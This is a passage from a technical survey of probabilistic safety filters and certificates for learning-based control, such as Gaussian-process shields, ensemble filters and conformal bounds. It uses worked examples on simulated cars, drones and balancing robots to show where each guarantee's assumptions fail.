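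Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that if the noise is unbounded, the system leaves the safe set in finite time with probability 1 under any controller. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) therefore uses the exit probability, the chance of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps.

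The filter's main theorem is consistent with this result, even though it has no time limit, because it caps the probability that the car is outside its limits at any one moment. A car can satisfy that cap forever and still leave its limits repeatedly.

An excursion that is certain in theory can also be too rare to matter. If the planned path in the lane example follows the centre line, the lane limit is about 17 standard deviations away, and nobody would expect the car to reach it in the lifetime of the universe. The result matters in practice when the risk at each step is noticeable, for example when the planned path runs close to the tightened limit.

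### Outside the tube but inside the lane

The car can leave the tube without breaking a constraint. The lane tube extends 13.4 centimetres to each side, so the plan may go up to 86.6 centimetres from the centre line. If the plan is at 60 centimetres and a gust pushes the car 20 centimetres further out, the car is outside its tube but still 20 centimetres inside the lane. Even when the plan runs exactly along that 86.6-centimetre limit, about half of the excursions are towards the centre of the road, so the car breaks the lane limit in about 1% of steps.

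The 2% is therefore an upper bound, and the actual probability of leaving the lane depends partly on the learned controller. Under the same certificate, a controller rewarded for cutting corners will keep the plan near the limit and leave the lane more often than a cautious one.

Mestres and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot walking along a corridor, with 400 runs for each version of their filter. Their condition allows at most a 10% risk of becoming unsafe at each step from any safe state, whatever happened before. The chance of staying safe for 20 steps is therefore at least 0.9^20, or about 12%, even if the steps are not independent. Up to 88% of runs could fail without breaking this guarantee, but far fewer did. Mestres and colleagues attribute the gap partly to inequalities that use little information about the noise, and partly to checking one state at a time instead of the whole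 trajectory.

The certificate covers only the instants when the controller samples the state, as Cosner and colleagues say of their own results. This hardly matters for a lane limit checked ten times a second, because the path of a car cornering at 5 metres per second squared bulges less than a centimetre outside the straight line between consecutive sampled positions.

### What the probability is taken over

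The noise behind the 98% varies from step to step, but the unknown constants describing a given car's brakes are fixed, and they either lie in the 99% region or don't. The 99% is therefore the engineers' degree of belief that they do.

A wrong prior can make this belief confident and false. Suppose engineers have tested many new cars that brake at 6 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and use this as the prior for a car with worn brakes that brakes at only 5. Ten test stops, each with a measurement error of 0.5, give an average of 5. The updated estimate is 5.7, with a 99% range from 5.5 to 5.9, well above the true value of 5. A vague prior would have given a wider range, from about 4.6 to 5.4, which includes the true value.

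The simulated car's prior was vague enough to avoid this problem, but the calculation also depends on the assumed size of the noise. If the real noise is 20% stronger than assumed, the region that should contain all 48 coefficients with 99% probability contains them with only about 65% probability. If it is twice as strong, the probability is below 0.01%. Wabersich and colleagues enclose this region cautiously, which would absorb some of the error, but nobody can say how much without knowing the real noise. The planning problem would still have a solution at every step, and the filter would keep certifying inputs at a nominal 98%. Wabersich and colleagues leave the choice of prior and noise distribution outside the scope of their paper.

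*Frequentist* bounds need no prior over the constants. They treat the true system as fixed and take the probability over the noise in the data, so a bound must hold with the stated probability for every system that meets the assumptions. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) argues that learning-based control with safety guarantees needs such bounds. It studies Gaussian processes, which learn a function from data and estimate the error at each point. Earlier frequentist bounds were so conservative that engineers often replaced them with smaller ad hoc values, which voids any guarantee that depends on the bounds.

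Even a frequentist bound depends on assumptions about the function. The most important for a Gaussian process is often the *length-scale*, roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. To test the effect of a wrong length-scale, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions with a length-scale of 0.2, drew 10,000 sets of 50 noisy measurements from each, and learned the functions with an assumed length-scale of 0.5. The bound failed more often than permitted for 13 of the 50 functions when the permitted failure rate was one in 10,000, and for two when it was one in ten.

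When Fiedler and colleagues generated the test functions in the standard way, none of these excess failures appeared. An engineer who relied on the standard test would have concluded that the wrong bound was sound. They also derive a wider bound that allows for the mismatch, and it held in every repetition. However, its average width was about 95, which is too wide to be of much use to a filter, since a function like the ones they plot stays within about 2 of zero.

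### Where there are no data

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, show that a wrong length-scale makes the error bound least reliable in the gaps between measurements. When data are sparse, a short and a long length-scale can fit them equally well. If the usual fitting procedure picks the long one, the estimated error grows too slowly with distance from the data. In their illustration, most of the true function in the gaps lies outside the error bound. They instead find a range of length-scales that fit the data and build the bound from the shortest. This method still depends on a prior, in this case over length-scales.

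For the simulated car, Wabersich and colleagues assume that the model error grows no further outside the region they searched. A real car would break this assumption. Far enough from the plan, the feedback commands more steering than the wheels can provide, so the model predicts a correction that the car cannot make. The difference between the predicted and actual corrections counts as model error, and it grows with the deviation. The proof requires a linear error equation to hold at all times, including after a large gust, but the equation no longer describes the car once the steering reaches its limit.

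This may not matter much in practice if the searched region is large and such gusts are extremely rare. Engineers could check that the car never leaves the region if the disturbance is bounded, but with Gaussian noise they can only make departures unlikely, and they would have to include the probability of a departure in the certificate.

### A certificate on a wet road

The braking car from the earlier sections shows how an ordinary change in conditions can invalidate a certificate. At 15 metres per second, it needs 18.75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 15²/(2 × 4) ≈ 28.1 metres. If the filter still starts braking 18.75 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 8.7 metres per second, or 31 kilometres per hour.

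The tightened limits do not close this gap. The simulated car's plan uses braking of at most 4.97 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 22.6 metres. On the wet road, a car that starts braking 22.6 metres from the obstacle still hits it at about 6.6 m/s.

The stated probability doesn't include the chance of rain. If all the data came from dry roads, the noise in them reflects only the gusts and bumps there, and the estimated braking strength is close to 6. On the wet road, each tenth of a second of full braking leaves the car 0.2 metres per second faster than a simple braking model predicts. This error is 20 standard deviations of the simulated car's noise, and it repeats in the same direction at every step. More data from dry roads would make the engineers more certain of an estimate that is wrong for wet roads.

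If 10% of driving takes place on wet roads and the certificate is worthless there, the guaranteed level over all driving is 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%. To restore the guarantee, engineers can assume braking of only 4 metres per second squared everywhere. A car 20.5 metres from an obstacle could then drive at no more than 12.8 metres per second, where the original filter allows slightly more than 15. They can also restrict the car to dry roads or estimate the grip while driving. (A later section covers experiments in which the real grip differed from the model's.)

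### Hazards outside the constraints

The wet road involves a quantity in the model, but other dangers do not appear in the model at all. The simulated car's constraints limit only its own motion, and its backup plan may end with the car still driving, which is safe only while nothing is in the way. The car could therefore hit a pedestrian who steps into the lane without violating any constraint.

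Engineers can add a constraint on the distance to other road users, but they need a model of what those people might do. If the model allows for every physically possible movement, the car may be unable to pass a pedestrian on the pavement at a reasonable speed. A narrower model makes driving practical, but the guarantee then depends on people behaving as the model predicts.

The proof also assumes that the measured state is correct. If a camera places an obstacle five metres too far away, the filter certifies inputs as if the car had five metres more clear road than it does. In a hardware test by Mestres and colleagues, an external motion-capture system supplied the robot's position. This is a sensible way to test a controller by itself, but a car on a public road must estimate its position and surroundings from its own sensors.

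Even a short delay can use up the safety margin. The braking car that is 20.5 metres from the obstacle has 1.75 metres to spare, and at 15 metres per second it loses that margin if the brakes respond 0.12 seconds later than the model assumes. A software fault can do more damage. The filter is a program, and an error in its code or a frozen computer can stop the backup controller's commands from reaching the brakes. A theorem about the planning problem does not cover such faults.

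### Checking the assumptions

Reviewers can raise these objections because the method's assumptions are explicit. They can find the figure of 6 metres per second squared in the model and ask whether it holds in rain. The assumptions about the road implicit in an unfiltered neural network would be much harder to find, since nobody has written them down.

The car can monitor some assumptions while it drives. At ten steps a second, about 12 steps a minute should fall outside a correctly calibrated 98% tube. If the car counts 60, the assumed noise or the model is probably wrong, and the car can slow down or hand over to a more cautious controller. Weak brakes are easy to detect once the car uses them, because the error in the speed is large compared with the noise. Testing them lightly early in the drive is therefore better than discovering the fault 18 metres from an obstacle.

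Data from conditions like those the robot will face also help. Before their hardware test, Mestres and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps on a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. A filter that assumed no disturbance consistently let the robot leave the permitted corridor, while one based on the recorded data succeeded in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to confirm any particular probability, but they show how much a realistic noise model can help.

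Some guarantees also require less detailed knowledge of the noise. The exit-probability bound of Cosner and colleagues requires only upper limits on the variance of the barrier function's next value and on how far it can fall below its mean. The bound remains valid if the noise distribution changes, as long as both limits still hold. But the second limit generally excludes Gaussian noise, so engineers again have to justify a maximum disturbance.

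Higher probabilities take longer to check. If the steps were independent, 9,000 steps without an excursion, or 15 minutes of driving, would give 95% confidence that the tube meets the 99.967% level. Checking the level needed for a one-hour guarantee would take about 150 hours of driving without an excursion. Both results would apply only to roads and weather like those in the test.

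## Guarantees for neural networks and other learned models

A tyre's grip levels off as the driver steers harder, so a linear model fitted to gentle driving can be badly wrong in a sharp swerve. The linear filter must treat the whole difference as model error and widen its tube to contain it. More flexible models can fit the curve, but the linear proof does not apply to them, because the planned input no longer cancels out of the error equation and there is usually no simple region that contains the true model with a known probability.

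### What a Gaussian process predicts

A Gaussian process assumes that similar states and inputs have similar effects. It predicts the change in state at a new point from recorded changes at nearby points, and it gives a standard deviation for each prediction. A *kernel* describes how closely two points are related. For a single variable, a common choice is

k(a, b) = s² exp(−(a − b)²/(2ℓ²))

where s is the standard deviation before any data come in and ℓ is the length-scale. After one measurement y at point a, with noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction at point b has

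- mean k(a, b)·y/(s² + σ²)
- variance s² − k(a, b)²/(s² + σ²)

Suppose engineers want to know how far a bend pushes a car sideways in a tenth of a second. They set s to 10 centimetres and ℓ to 5 metres per second. One test at 10 metres per second gives a push of 6 centimetres, with measurement noise of 1 centimetre.

| Speed | Predicted push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.9 cm | 1.0 cm |
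| 12 m/s | 5.5 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 15 m/s | 3.6 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 20 m/s | 0.8 cm | 9.9 cm |

A real bend would push the car harder at 20 metres per second than at 10. The prediction falls because the model returns to its default value of zero far from the data. Only the large standard deviation shows that the prediction is unreliable.

A band of 2.33 standard deviations contains the true value at one speed with 98% probability, if the kernel is right. A filter that plans through many states needs a band that holds at all of them at once. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, uses a known result that such a band extends β standard deviations either way, with

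β = B + 4σ√(τ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here B limits how complicated the true function can be, τ measures how much the data could reveal about it, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With B = 2, σ = 0.1 and τ = 10 (in units where s is 1), β is 3.6 for a failure probability of 1% and 4.0 for one in a million. Requiring a much lower failure probability therefore raises β only slightly, but the engineers have to assume a value for B.

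### From one step to a whole backup run

After one step, the car's position is uncertain, so the next prediction has an uncertain starting point. The exact distribution is then no longer Gaussian and has no simple formula. Goodall uses *moment matching*, which calculates its mean and covariance and continues with a Gaussian that has the same two values. If Δ(t) is the predicted change in state, the covariance follows

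Σ(t) = Σ(t−1) + Σ_Δ(t) + cov[x(t−1), Δ(t)] + cov[Δ(t), x(t−1)]

In the lane example, the feedback halves the sideways deviation at every step and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The change Δ is minus half the current deviation plus the noise. Its variance is Σ(t−1)/4 + 25, and each of the two covariance terms is −Σ(t−1)/2. Adding these three terms to Σ(t−1) gives Σ(t−1)/4 + 25, the same recursion as for the linear model. If the deviation instead grew by 10% per step, the standard deviation would reach 73 centimetres after 20 steps, whereas in the linear example it levels off at 5.8.

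The recursion adds the model's uncertainty at each step as if it were new random noise. But the true function is fixed, so the model makes much the same error each time the car passes through similar states. These errors add up, as with the steady crosswind described earlier, so the calculated ellipsoids can be too small.

### A predictive filter for nonlinear models

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, bound the model error instead of calculating its distribution at each step. They write the dynamics as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k); θ), where the unknown constants θ have a probability distribution estimated from data. The planner uses their mean. The dynamics contain no random noise, so the probability mainly expresses a degree of belief about θ. The filter aims to satisfy

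Pr(x(k) ∈ X and u(k) ∈ U for every k from 0 to N̄) ≥ p_S

This requirement covers a whole run of N̄ steps. The risk does not have to be divided among the steps, because the constants do not change during the drive. The guarantee does not cover gusts of wind.

Each plan starts from the measured state, and its limits become stricter with every step into the future. At step i, the planner gives up a fraction

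ε_i = ε(1 − r^i)/(1 − r)

of each limit. Here ε is the allowance for one step's model error, and r is the factor by which a suitable tracking controller could shrink a deviation in one step. Suppose the model error moves the car by up to 5 centimetres per step and r is one half. In a lane with a limit of 1 metre, the plan must stay within 95 centimetres at its first step, 92.5 at its second and 91.25 at its third, and the limit never falls below 90.

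These numbers leave exactly enough room for a new plan. After one step, the car can be 5 centimetres from its predicted position. A plan that steers back towards the old path starts 5 centimetres from it, and is 2.5 centimetres away after one step and 1.25 after two. The limit at each point on the old path is now looser by the same amount, so the new plan fits. The filter never runs the tracking controller, because the planner can find the correction by itself, and the proof requires only that such a controller exists. The new plan is one step shorter than the old one, so the filter relies on the shrinking horizon described earlier.

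A single error bound for all speeds would have to cover the worst row in the table above. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore use a *confidence map*, which assigns a set of plausible errors to each state and input. The planner may use only states and inputs for which this set fits within the allowance. If the allowance were 12 centimetres and the map used three standard deviations, plans could include 12 metres per second but not 15. New measurements near 12 metres per second would then make higher speeds available. With probability p_S, the map must contain the true error for all states and inputs at once, so a map built from a Gaussian process needs a band like the one with β above.

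### Recovery to a known invariant set

Goodall's *shield* uses a fixed backup law instead of a planned trajectory. At every step, it predicts the next N states, assuming that the learned controller sets the next input and the backup law sets all later ones, and calculates a confidence ellipsoid for each state. If every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last one lies in a known invariant set, the shield applies the learned controller's input. Otherwise, the backup law takes over.

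The proof starts with the system in the invariant set. Suppose the shield has a recovery route at step t, meaning that the backup law would return the system to the invariant set with probability at least 1 − ε_t. If the next check succeeds, the shield has a new route. If it fails, the backup law follows the old one. Adding up the risks over T steps gives a failure probability of at most ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_T. For a run of 1,000 steps with a tolerance of one in 10,000 at each, the system stays safe with a probability of at least 90%.

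The guarantee can also cover an unlimited run if the tolerances shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. Goodall suggests ε_t = ε/((t+1)²π²). With ε = 2% and ten steps a second, the ellipsoids' radius grows from 2.9 standard deviations at the start to 7.0 after an hour. Goodall assumes bounded disturbances, so this is consistent with the result that unbounded noise eventually drives any system out of its safe set.

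The theorem requires a backup law and an invariant set in advance. To compute that set, someone must already have a good model of the dynamics near the resting point, although the shield can learn the dynamics elsewhere. The backup law must also keep the system in the set for every possible measurement error. Taken literally, this is impossible with the paper's Gaussian measurement noise, since a large enough error would make a linear backup law command the wrong input.

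The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated with probability 1 − δ, so the total risk is up to ε + δ. There is no guarantee until the model is well calibrated, and Goodall reports violations early in training.

Another assumption is that the predicted states are close enough to Gaussian for moment matching. Goodall tested this with 5,000 samples per step from the learned model. On a task with an obstacle, the samples failed the test at every step from 12 to 20, although Goodall regards most of the departures from a Gaussian as negligible. A sample of this size provides little evidence about a tolerance of one in 10,000, because on average fewer than one of the 5,000 would fall that far out.

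The proof also uses the tolerance for one ellipsoid as the tolerance for the whole recovery. The radius is correct for the risk of crossing one flat limit at one moment. With upper and lower limits on four variables and 100 recovery steps, a risk of one in 10,000 for each limit at each step could add up to as much as 8%. The actual risk is probably much lower, because many of these crossings would happen together or be very unlikely, but an engineer who wants to guarantee the stated level would have to divide the tolerance further.

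Sampling would avoid the Gaussian assumption, but it takes too long. To show with 99% confidence that at most one recovery in 10,000 fails, the computer would need to simulate about 46,000 recoveries without a failure, then simulate as many again at the next step. The samples would still come from the learned model, so they could not reveal its errors.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets and many state variables. Many reinforcement-learning systems instead use a *probabilistic ensemble*, several neural networks trained separately on the same data. Each network predicts the next state and the size of the noise. Differences between their predictions indicate a lack of data.

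A predictive filter can choose an unsafe plan when its networks' training data have a gap. Suppose the data contain no hard braking at high speed, and the networks happen to predict twice the real deceleration for this manoeuvre. When the filter searches for a plan that stops before an obstacle, it will tend to pick this manoeuvre because the false prediction makes it look safe.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, add a constraint that rules out such plans. For a single state variable, they calculate

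G = (noise variance)/(noise variance + variance between the networks' predictions)

and allow only states and inputs where G is at least some threshold ξ. Suppose five networks predict sideways positions of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimetres, and each estimates noise with a standard deviation of 2. The variance between them is 0.4, so G = 4/4.4, or about 0.91. If they predict 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 centimetres, the variance is 32 and G is about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.8, the planner could use the first state but not the second. With several variables, the filter uses the average of G over them. The limit must hold throughout the tube as well as along the planned path.

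The constraint measures agreement, and the proof assumes that networks that agree are also accurate. Five networks trained only on dry roads can agree perfectly about braking and all be wrong in the rain, because their inputs don't indicate whether the road is wet. The threshold of 0.8 also permits differences of up to half the standard deviation of the noise. The tube doesn't include these differences, because the proof assumes the combined prediction has no bias wherever G is high enough.

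### Reachable sets from an ensemble

Frauenknecht and colleagues model the noise as bounded, so their theorem guarantees that the real state always lies in the calculated tube, not just with high probability, if the assumptions hold. They surround the planned path with an ellipsoid and enlarge it at each step to account for new noise and the curvature of the dynamics.

In one dimension, the half-widths simply add. With feedback that halves the deviation and noise of at most 5 centimetres, the tube of a linear system levels off at 10. The allowance for curvature grows with the square of the width. Suppose it is 0.01w² centimetres for a tube of half-width w. The next half-width is then

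0.5w + 5 + 0.01w²

and the tube levels off at 13.8 centimetres. If the noise can reach 7 centimetres, the tube never levels off. Without the curvature term it would have stopped at 14. A moderate increase in noise can therefore leave the planner with no usable plan, even with an accurate model.

The backup plan is again the old plan shifted by one step, with the terminal controller appended. A new measurement collapses the tube to a point, so the new tube should be narrower than what remains of the old one. With nonlinear dynamics this may not happen, because the new plan passes through slightly different states where the noise or the curvature could be larger. Frauenknecht and colleagues explicitly assume that the new tube is narrower. They also assume an initial controller with an invariant set around the starting states. Data recorded with this controller make the networks reliable there.

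As training continues, their filter adds earlier tubes to the terminal set. These tubes stay valid only if the model never gets worse in a region where it was already reliable. This is a strong assumption for neural networks, because training on new data can change their predictions anywhere. The version they ran with reinforcement learning omits the curvature allowance and the feedback, and it softens the constraints. They state that these simplifications break the formal guarantee.

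### Bounding the deviation for a whole run

If the model is accurate and noise is the main problem, an engineer can bound the distance between the real and planned trajectories directly. Liu and colleagues do this with the number L, the largest factor by which the gap between two trajectories can grow in one step if both receive the same input. When L is below 1, the simplest form of their tube has the radius

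r_t = σ √((1 − L^(2t))/(1 − L²)) √(c_1·n + c_2·ln(2T/δ))

after t steps. The number of state variables is n, and σ is the size of the sub-Gaussian noise. The constants are c_1 = −ln(1−s)/s and c_2 = 2/s, where the engineer picks s between 0 and 1 to make the tube narrow. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real state stays in the tube for all T steps.

In the lane example, L is 0.5 and σ is 5 centimetres. For a 98% guarantee over 60 steps, Liu and colleagues' tube needs a radius of about 27 centimetres. If the noise were known to be Gaussian, dividing the risk equally among the steps would require a radius of about 21 centimetres. The radius of Liu and colleagues' tube increases to only 33 centimetres for a 99.99% guarantee over the same 60 steps, and to 34 centimetres for a 98% guarantee over an hour.

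The result depends far more on L than on the probability. If L is 1, the radius for the 60-step guarantee is about 1.3 metres, which is wider than the lane. If L is 1.1, the radius reaches about 120 metres by the last step. A car without steering feedback does not return to its path by itself, so its L is at least 1. The planner's corrections don't lower L, because Liu and colleagues apply the same input to the real and the planned system. Engineers therefore have to include a stabilising feedback law in the dynamics before calculating L.

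The plan continues from its own prediction and ends in a terminal set, so the shifted-plan argument works as in the linear scheme. However, the planner uses the true function f. If engineers replace f with a learned function, they have to add the learned function's error to the tube.

### Filters that look one step ahead

*Probabilistic control barrier functions*, such as the one Mestres and colleagues used for the walking robot, limit the risk from the present state instead of planning a trajectory. A simple version of the condition is

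Pr(h(x(k+1)) ≥ 0, given x(k) and u(k)) ≥ 1 − δ

where h is the barrier function. In the lane example with δ = 0.1%, the filter has to aim for a point at least 3.09 × 5 ≈ 15.5 centimetres inside the limit. Over 60 steps, the probability of staying safe is then at least 0.999^60, or about 94%.

As with an ordinary barrier function, every state in the safe set must have a permitted input that satisfies the filter's condition. Suppose the car is 99 centimetres from the centre line and can steer back by at most 10 centimetres in one step. At best it can aim for 89 centimetres, which leaves a margin of 2.2 standard deviations and a 1.4% risk of leaving the lane. No permitted input meets the 0.1% limit, so this state cannot belong to the safe set. A set of states can be shown to qualify by finding a backup law whose input satisfies the condition in every one of them. When the distribution of the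 next state comes from a learned model, the filter's probability is correct only if the model's distribution is correct.

A chance constraint also ignores how far the car goes over the limit. Suppose a gust occurs in 1% of steps and the car has a margin of 20 centimetres. A filter that permits a 1% risk accepts the gust whether it pushes the car 21 centimetres or 3 metres. *Risk-sensitive* filters often use the *conditional value at risk*, the average over the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the total. If the average over the worst 1% must stay within the limit, the car needs a margin of 21 centimetres for the weaker gust and 3 metres for the stronger one.

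This changes little for Gaussian noise, where the margin rises from 2.33 to 2.67 standard deviations. It matters when rare disturbances are very large, but such disturbances are also the hardest to estimate. In a record of 300 transitions, like the simulated car's, the worst 1% is three transitions.

### Conformal prediction

All the methods described so far need the model to supply an error bound or a distribution. *Conformal prediction* gets a bound by ranking the errors the model has made on data kept out of training. Suppose nine test predictions were wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 centimetres. If the next error arises under the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of taking one of the first eight places, which would make it at most 9 centimetres. The model can be a neural network of any quality,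 but a poor one makes large errors and so gets a wide bound.

The errors within one drive depend on each other, so an engineer who wants a guarantee for whole drives should take one number from each drive, such as the largest one-step prediction error. With 49 test drives, the largest of these numbers bounds the errors in the next drive with 98% probability. A robust predictive filter can use this bound as its disturbance limit. The shifted-plan proof then applies throughout any drive in which the bound holds.

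The 98% is an average over possible sets of test drives. There is an 8% chance of drawing a set whose bound covers fewer than 95% of future drives. The 49 drives must also be *exchangeable* with the new one, meaning that their order carries no information. A change from dry to wet roads breaks this condition. A controller that changes after every episode also breaks it, because it takes the car to new states, where the model's errors may be larger than any in the test drives. Even installing the new bound changes how the filter intervenes, and therefore how the car drives.

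### Adaptive conformal filters

An adaptive version updates its margin as errors come in. At each step, the computer takes the margin from past errors so that a fraction α_t of them would exceed it. If the next error exceeds the margin, this counts as a miss. For a target miss rate of a, the computer then sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(a − m_t)

where m_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a = 2% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.98 percentage points and a correct prediction raises it by 0.02. The margin therefore widens quickly after a miss and narrows slowly afterwards.

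Summing these updates over T steps shows that the number of misses equals aT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ. When α_t reaches zero or less, the margin becomes infinite and no error can exceed it, so α_t cannot fall below −0.0098. If α_1 is also 2%, there are at most 0.02T + 2.98 misses. This allows up to four misses in 60 steps and 722 in an hour, or about one every five seconds. The bound requires no assumptions about the noise, the road or the model.

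However, it guarantees nothing about any single state. The permitted misses could all occur as the car approaches obstacles. The margin also widens only after a miss. If the margin becomes infinite, no plan can satisfy it, so the filter has to follow a stored backup plan, which was safe only for errors within an earlier, finite margin. If engineers cap the margin to keep planning possible, the limit on the number of misses no longer holds.

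### Comparing the guarantees

The nonlinear predictive filter, the complete version of the ensemble filter and the high-probability tube have proofs that apply to the real system under their stated assumptions. The one-step filters do too if the distribution of the next state is correct. Goodall's shield also has a theorem, but its probability is better read as a calibrated estimate, because the predictions are only approximately Gaussian and the proof does not add up the risks within a recovery. Conformal prediction gives a calibrated estimate from past errors, with a proof that the calibration carries over to an exchangeable drive. The adaptive version has a proven limit on the number of prediction errors, but this does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

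| Method | Source of the probability | Time covered | Main assumption | Role of the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear predictive filter | Belief about the model's constants | Whole run | Confidence map is right everywhere | Shifted plan, then terminal controller |
| Gaussian-process shield | Model uncertainty and noise | Whole run | Calibrated, nearly Gaussian predictions | Fixed law returns to a known invariant set |
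| Ensemble filter, complete version | None, since it covers all permitted noise | Unlimited | Networks that agree are accurate | Shifted plan, then terminal controller |
| High-probability tube | Noise | Whole run of limited length | Planner uses the true dynamics | Planned state stays in a terminal set |
| Probabilistic barrier function | Noise in the next step | One step, renewed each time | Correct distribution of the next state | Shows that a permitted input exists |
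| Risk-sensitive filter | Noise, weighted by severity | Usually one step | Correct estimate of rare, large disturbances | Shows that a permitted input exists |
| Conformal filter | Random order of test drives and new drive | One drive | New drive resembles the test drives | Robust plan with the calibrated bound |
| Adaptive conformal filter | None, since it limits a count of errors | Long-run average | Filter can act on an infinite margin | Takes over when no plan fits the margin |

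## Controlled experiments in simulation and on hardware

Experiments can show, for one system at a time, how often a filter intervenes, how much it reduces performance, and whether the real machine behaves as the model assumes. An engineer cannot learn these things from the guarantees. Researchers have tested filters on simulated cars and robots, model cars, small drones and, in 2026, a full-size car whose driver was trying to leave the road.

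### The certified car

Wabersich and colleagues tested their probabilistic filter on the simulated car on the narrow road, using the 98% level and the model from the 30-second drive. The filter planned 30 steps, or three seconds, ahead. The controller it filtered was a linear driving rule. After each episode of 60 steps, Bayesian optimisation chose new settings for the rule, balancing settings that seemed likely to do well against unfamiliar ones that might do better. The score depended on how closely the car followed the path and how large its inputs were, with no penalty for leaving the road.

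The car left the road in many of the first 30 episodes without the filter and in none of them with it. The filter had to correct the initial driving rule substantially, but after 30 episodes the rule had improved and the filter intervened much less. Over 100 experiments, Wabersich and colleagues found that the filtered car learned slightly more slowly on average and ended with a slightly worse score.

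A 98% level permits about 36 steps outside the limits in 30 episodes of 60 steps. If the car had violated the limits that often, in short violations spread over the episodes, 30 clean episodes in a row would have been practically impossible. Either the filter was much safer than its certificate requires, or its violations would be concentrated in rare episodes. The first is plausible because the bound on the model error is deliberately cautious. The second is plausible because, if the car's true constants lay outside the region that the engineers allowed for, the same error could cause violations in many episodes.

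### What a simulator can test

Suppose an engineer designs a 98% tube by assuming that gusts follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, then tests the filter in a simulator that draws gusts from the same distribution. The car should stay in its tube in about 98% of steps. A rate of only 90% would mean there is a mistake in the code or the mathematics, while 99.9% would mean the tube is wider than necessary. These results are useful, but they give no information about real gusts, because both the simulator and the filter are based on the same assumed distribution.

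The simulated car of Wabersich and colleagues differs from the filter's assumptions in one respect. In the filter's linear model, a given steering angle turns the car equally fast at every speed, but in the simulator the same angle turns it about 50% faster at 19.8 metres per second than at 10. The filter tolerated this error. However, the simulated brakes and tyres were the same as in the 30-second recording, so the experiment did not test a change in weather.

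Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, tested a safety filter on a linear simulation of a two-wheeled balancing robot. The filter has to limit the robot's position and tilt with the same motor torque, so the two requirements can conflict. Fikri ran all 16 combinations of extreme model errors at the edge of the assumed range. The robot stayed within its limits every time, moving at most 7.4 centimetres and tilting at most 12 degrees.

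But the largest torque the filter used was 1.173 newton metres, and the motor could deliver only 1.18, so a motor 1% weaker than assumed could not have delivered it. At the tightest moment, the range of safe torques was only 0.007 newton metres wide. If that range disappears, no torque satisfies all the safety conditions and the guarantee no longer applies. Fikri's guarantee does not generally cover errors in how strongly the motor acts on the robot, and testing the corners of the assumed range does not show what happens outside it.

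A simulator is also a good place to compare filters, because each can start from exactly the same state. AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, did this with a simulated drone that had to descend through five gates, each 84 centimetres wide. The wind reversed without warning on the way down, and an unknown payload made the drone 30% heavier. Their filter stores 11,341 candidate models with different winds, drag and payloads. At every step, it looks for the models that best predicted the last tenth of a second and applies a barrier condition to those. Each filter flew from the same 26 random starting points:

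| Filter | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of candidate models | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Robust adaptive filter | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| L1 adaptive filter | 18 | 24 | 16 |
| Disturbance observer | 16 | 26 | 16 |
| Worst-case filter | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed model | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case filter avoided every collision because it made the drone climb out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never come back. Judging a filter therefore requires measuring how much it intervenes as well as counting collisions. On the starts compared, the robust adaptive filter changed the drone's commands about nine times as much as the bank of models did.

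The table probably overstates the bank's advantage. The simulator used the same equations as the candidate models, though the grid of candidates did not contain the exact wind, drag and payload. The three adaptive competitors could not represent the payload's effect on the drone's response to thrust. Every collision by an adaptive competitor also came after its filter had failed to find a permitted input and the program had sent the unfiltered command to the rotors. A stored backup plan might have prevented some of these crashes.

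Sometimes the program tested in simulation differs from the one analyzed in the proof, as with the simplified ensemble filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues. Such a simulation can show that a method is promising but cannot confirm the guarantee.

### Giving the filter the wrong grip

A simulator can test an assumption if the simulated machine can violate it. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) did this with tyre grip in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. They trained a neural network to approximate the safe set of a car with eight state variables. The network's inputs include the shape of the road ahead and the friction coefficient, which, multiplied by the acceleration due to gravity, gives roughly the hardest possible braking. A coefficient of 0.92 allows about 9 metres per second squared, and the 4 metres per second squared in the earlier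 wet-road example corresponds to about 0.4.

The controller behind the filter deliberately drove too fast, and without a filter it left the road in every run. Sahin and colleagues then compared a filter trained only for a coefficient of 0.92 with one that received the true coefficient. The tracks were absent from the second filter's training data, and there were 30 runs at each grip level:

| True friction coefficient | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
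|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs off the road, filter trained for 0.92 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 43% | 53% | 53% |
| Runs off the road, filter given the true value | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps with an intervention, true value | 78% | 74% | 74% | 71% | 70% | 70% |
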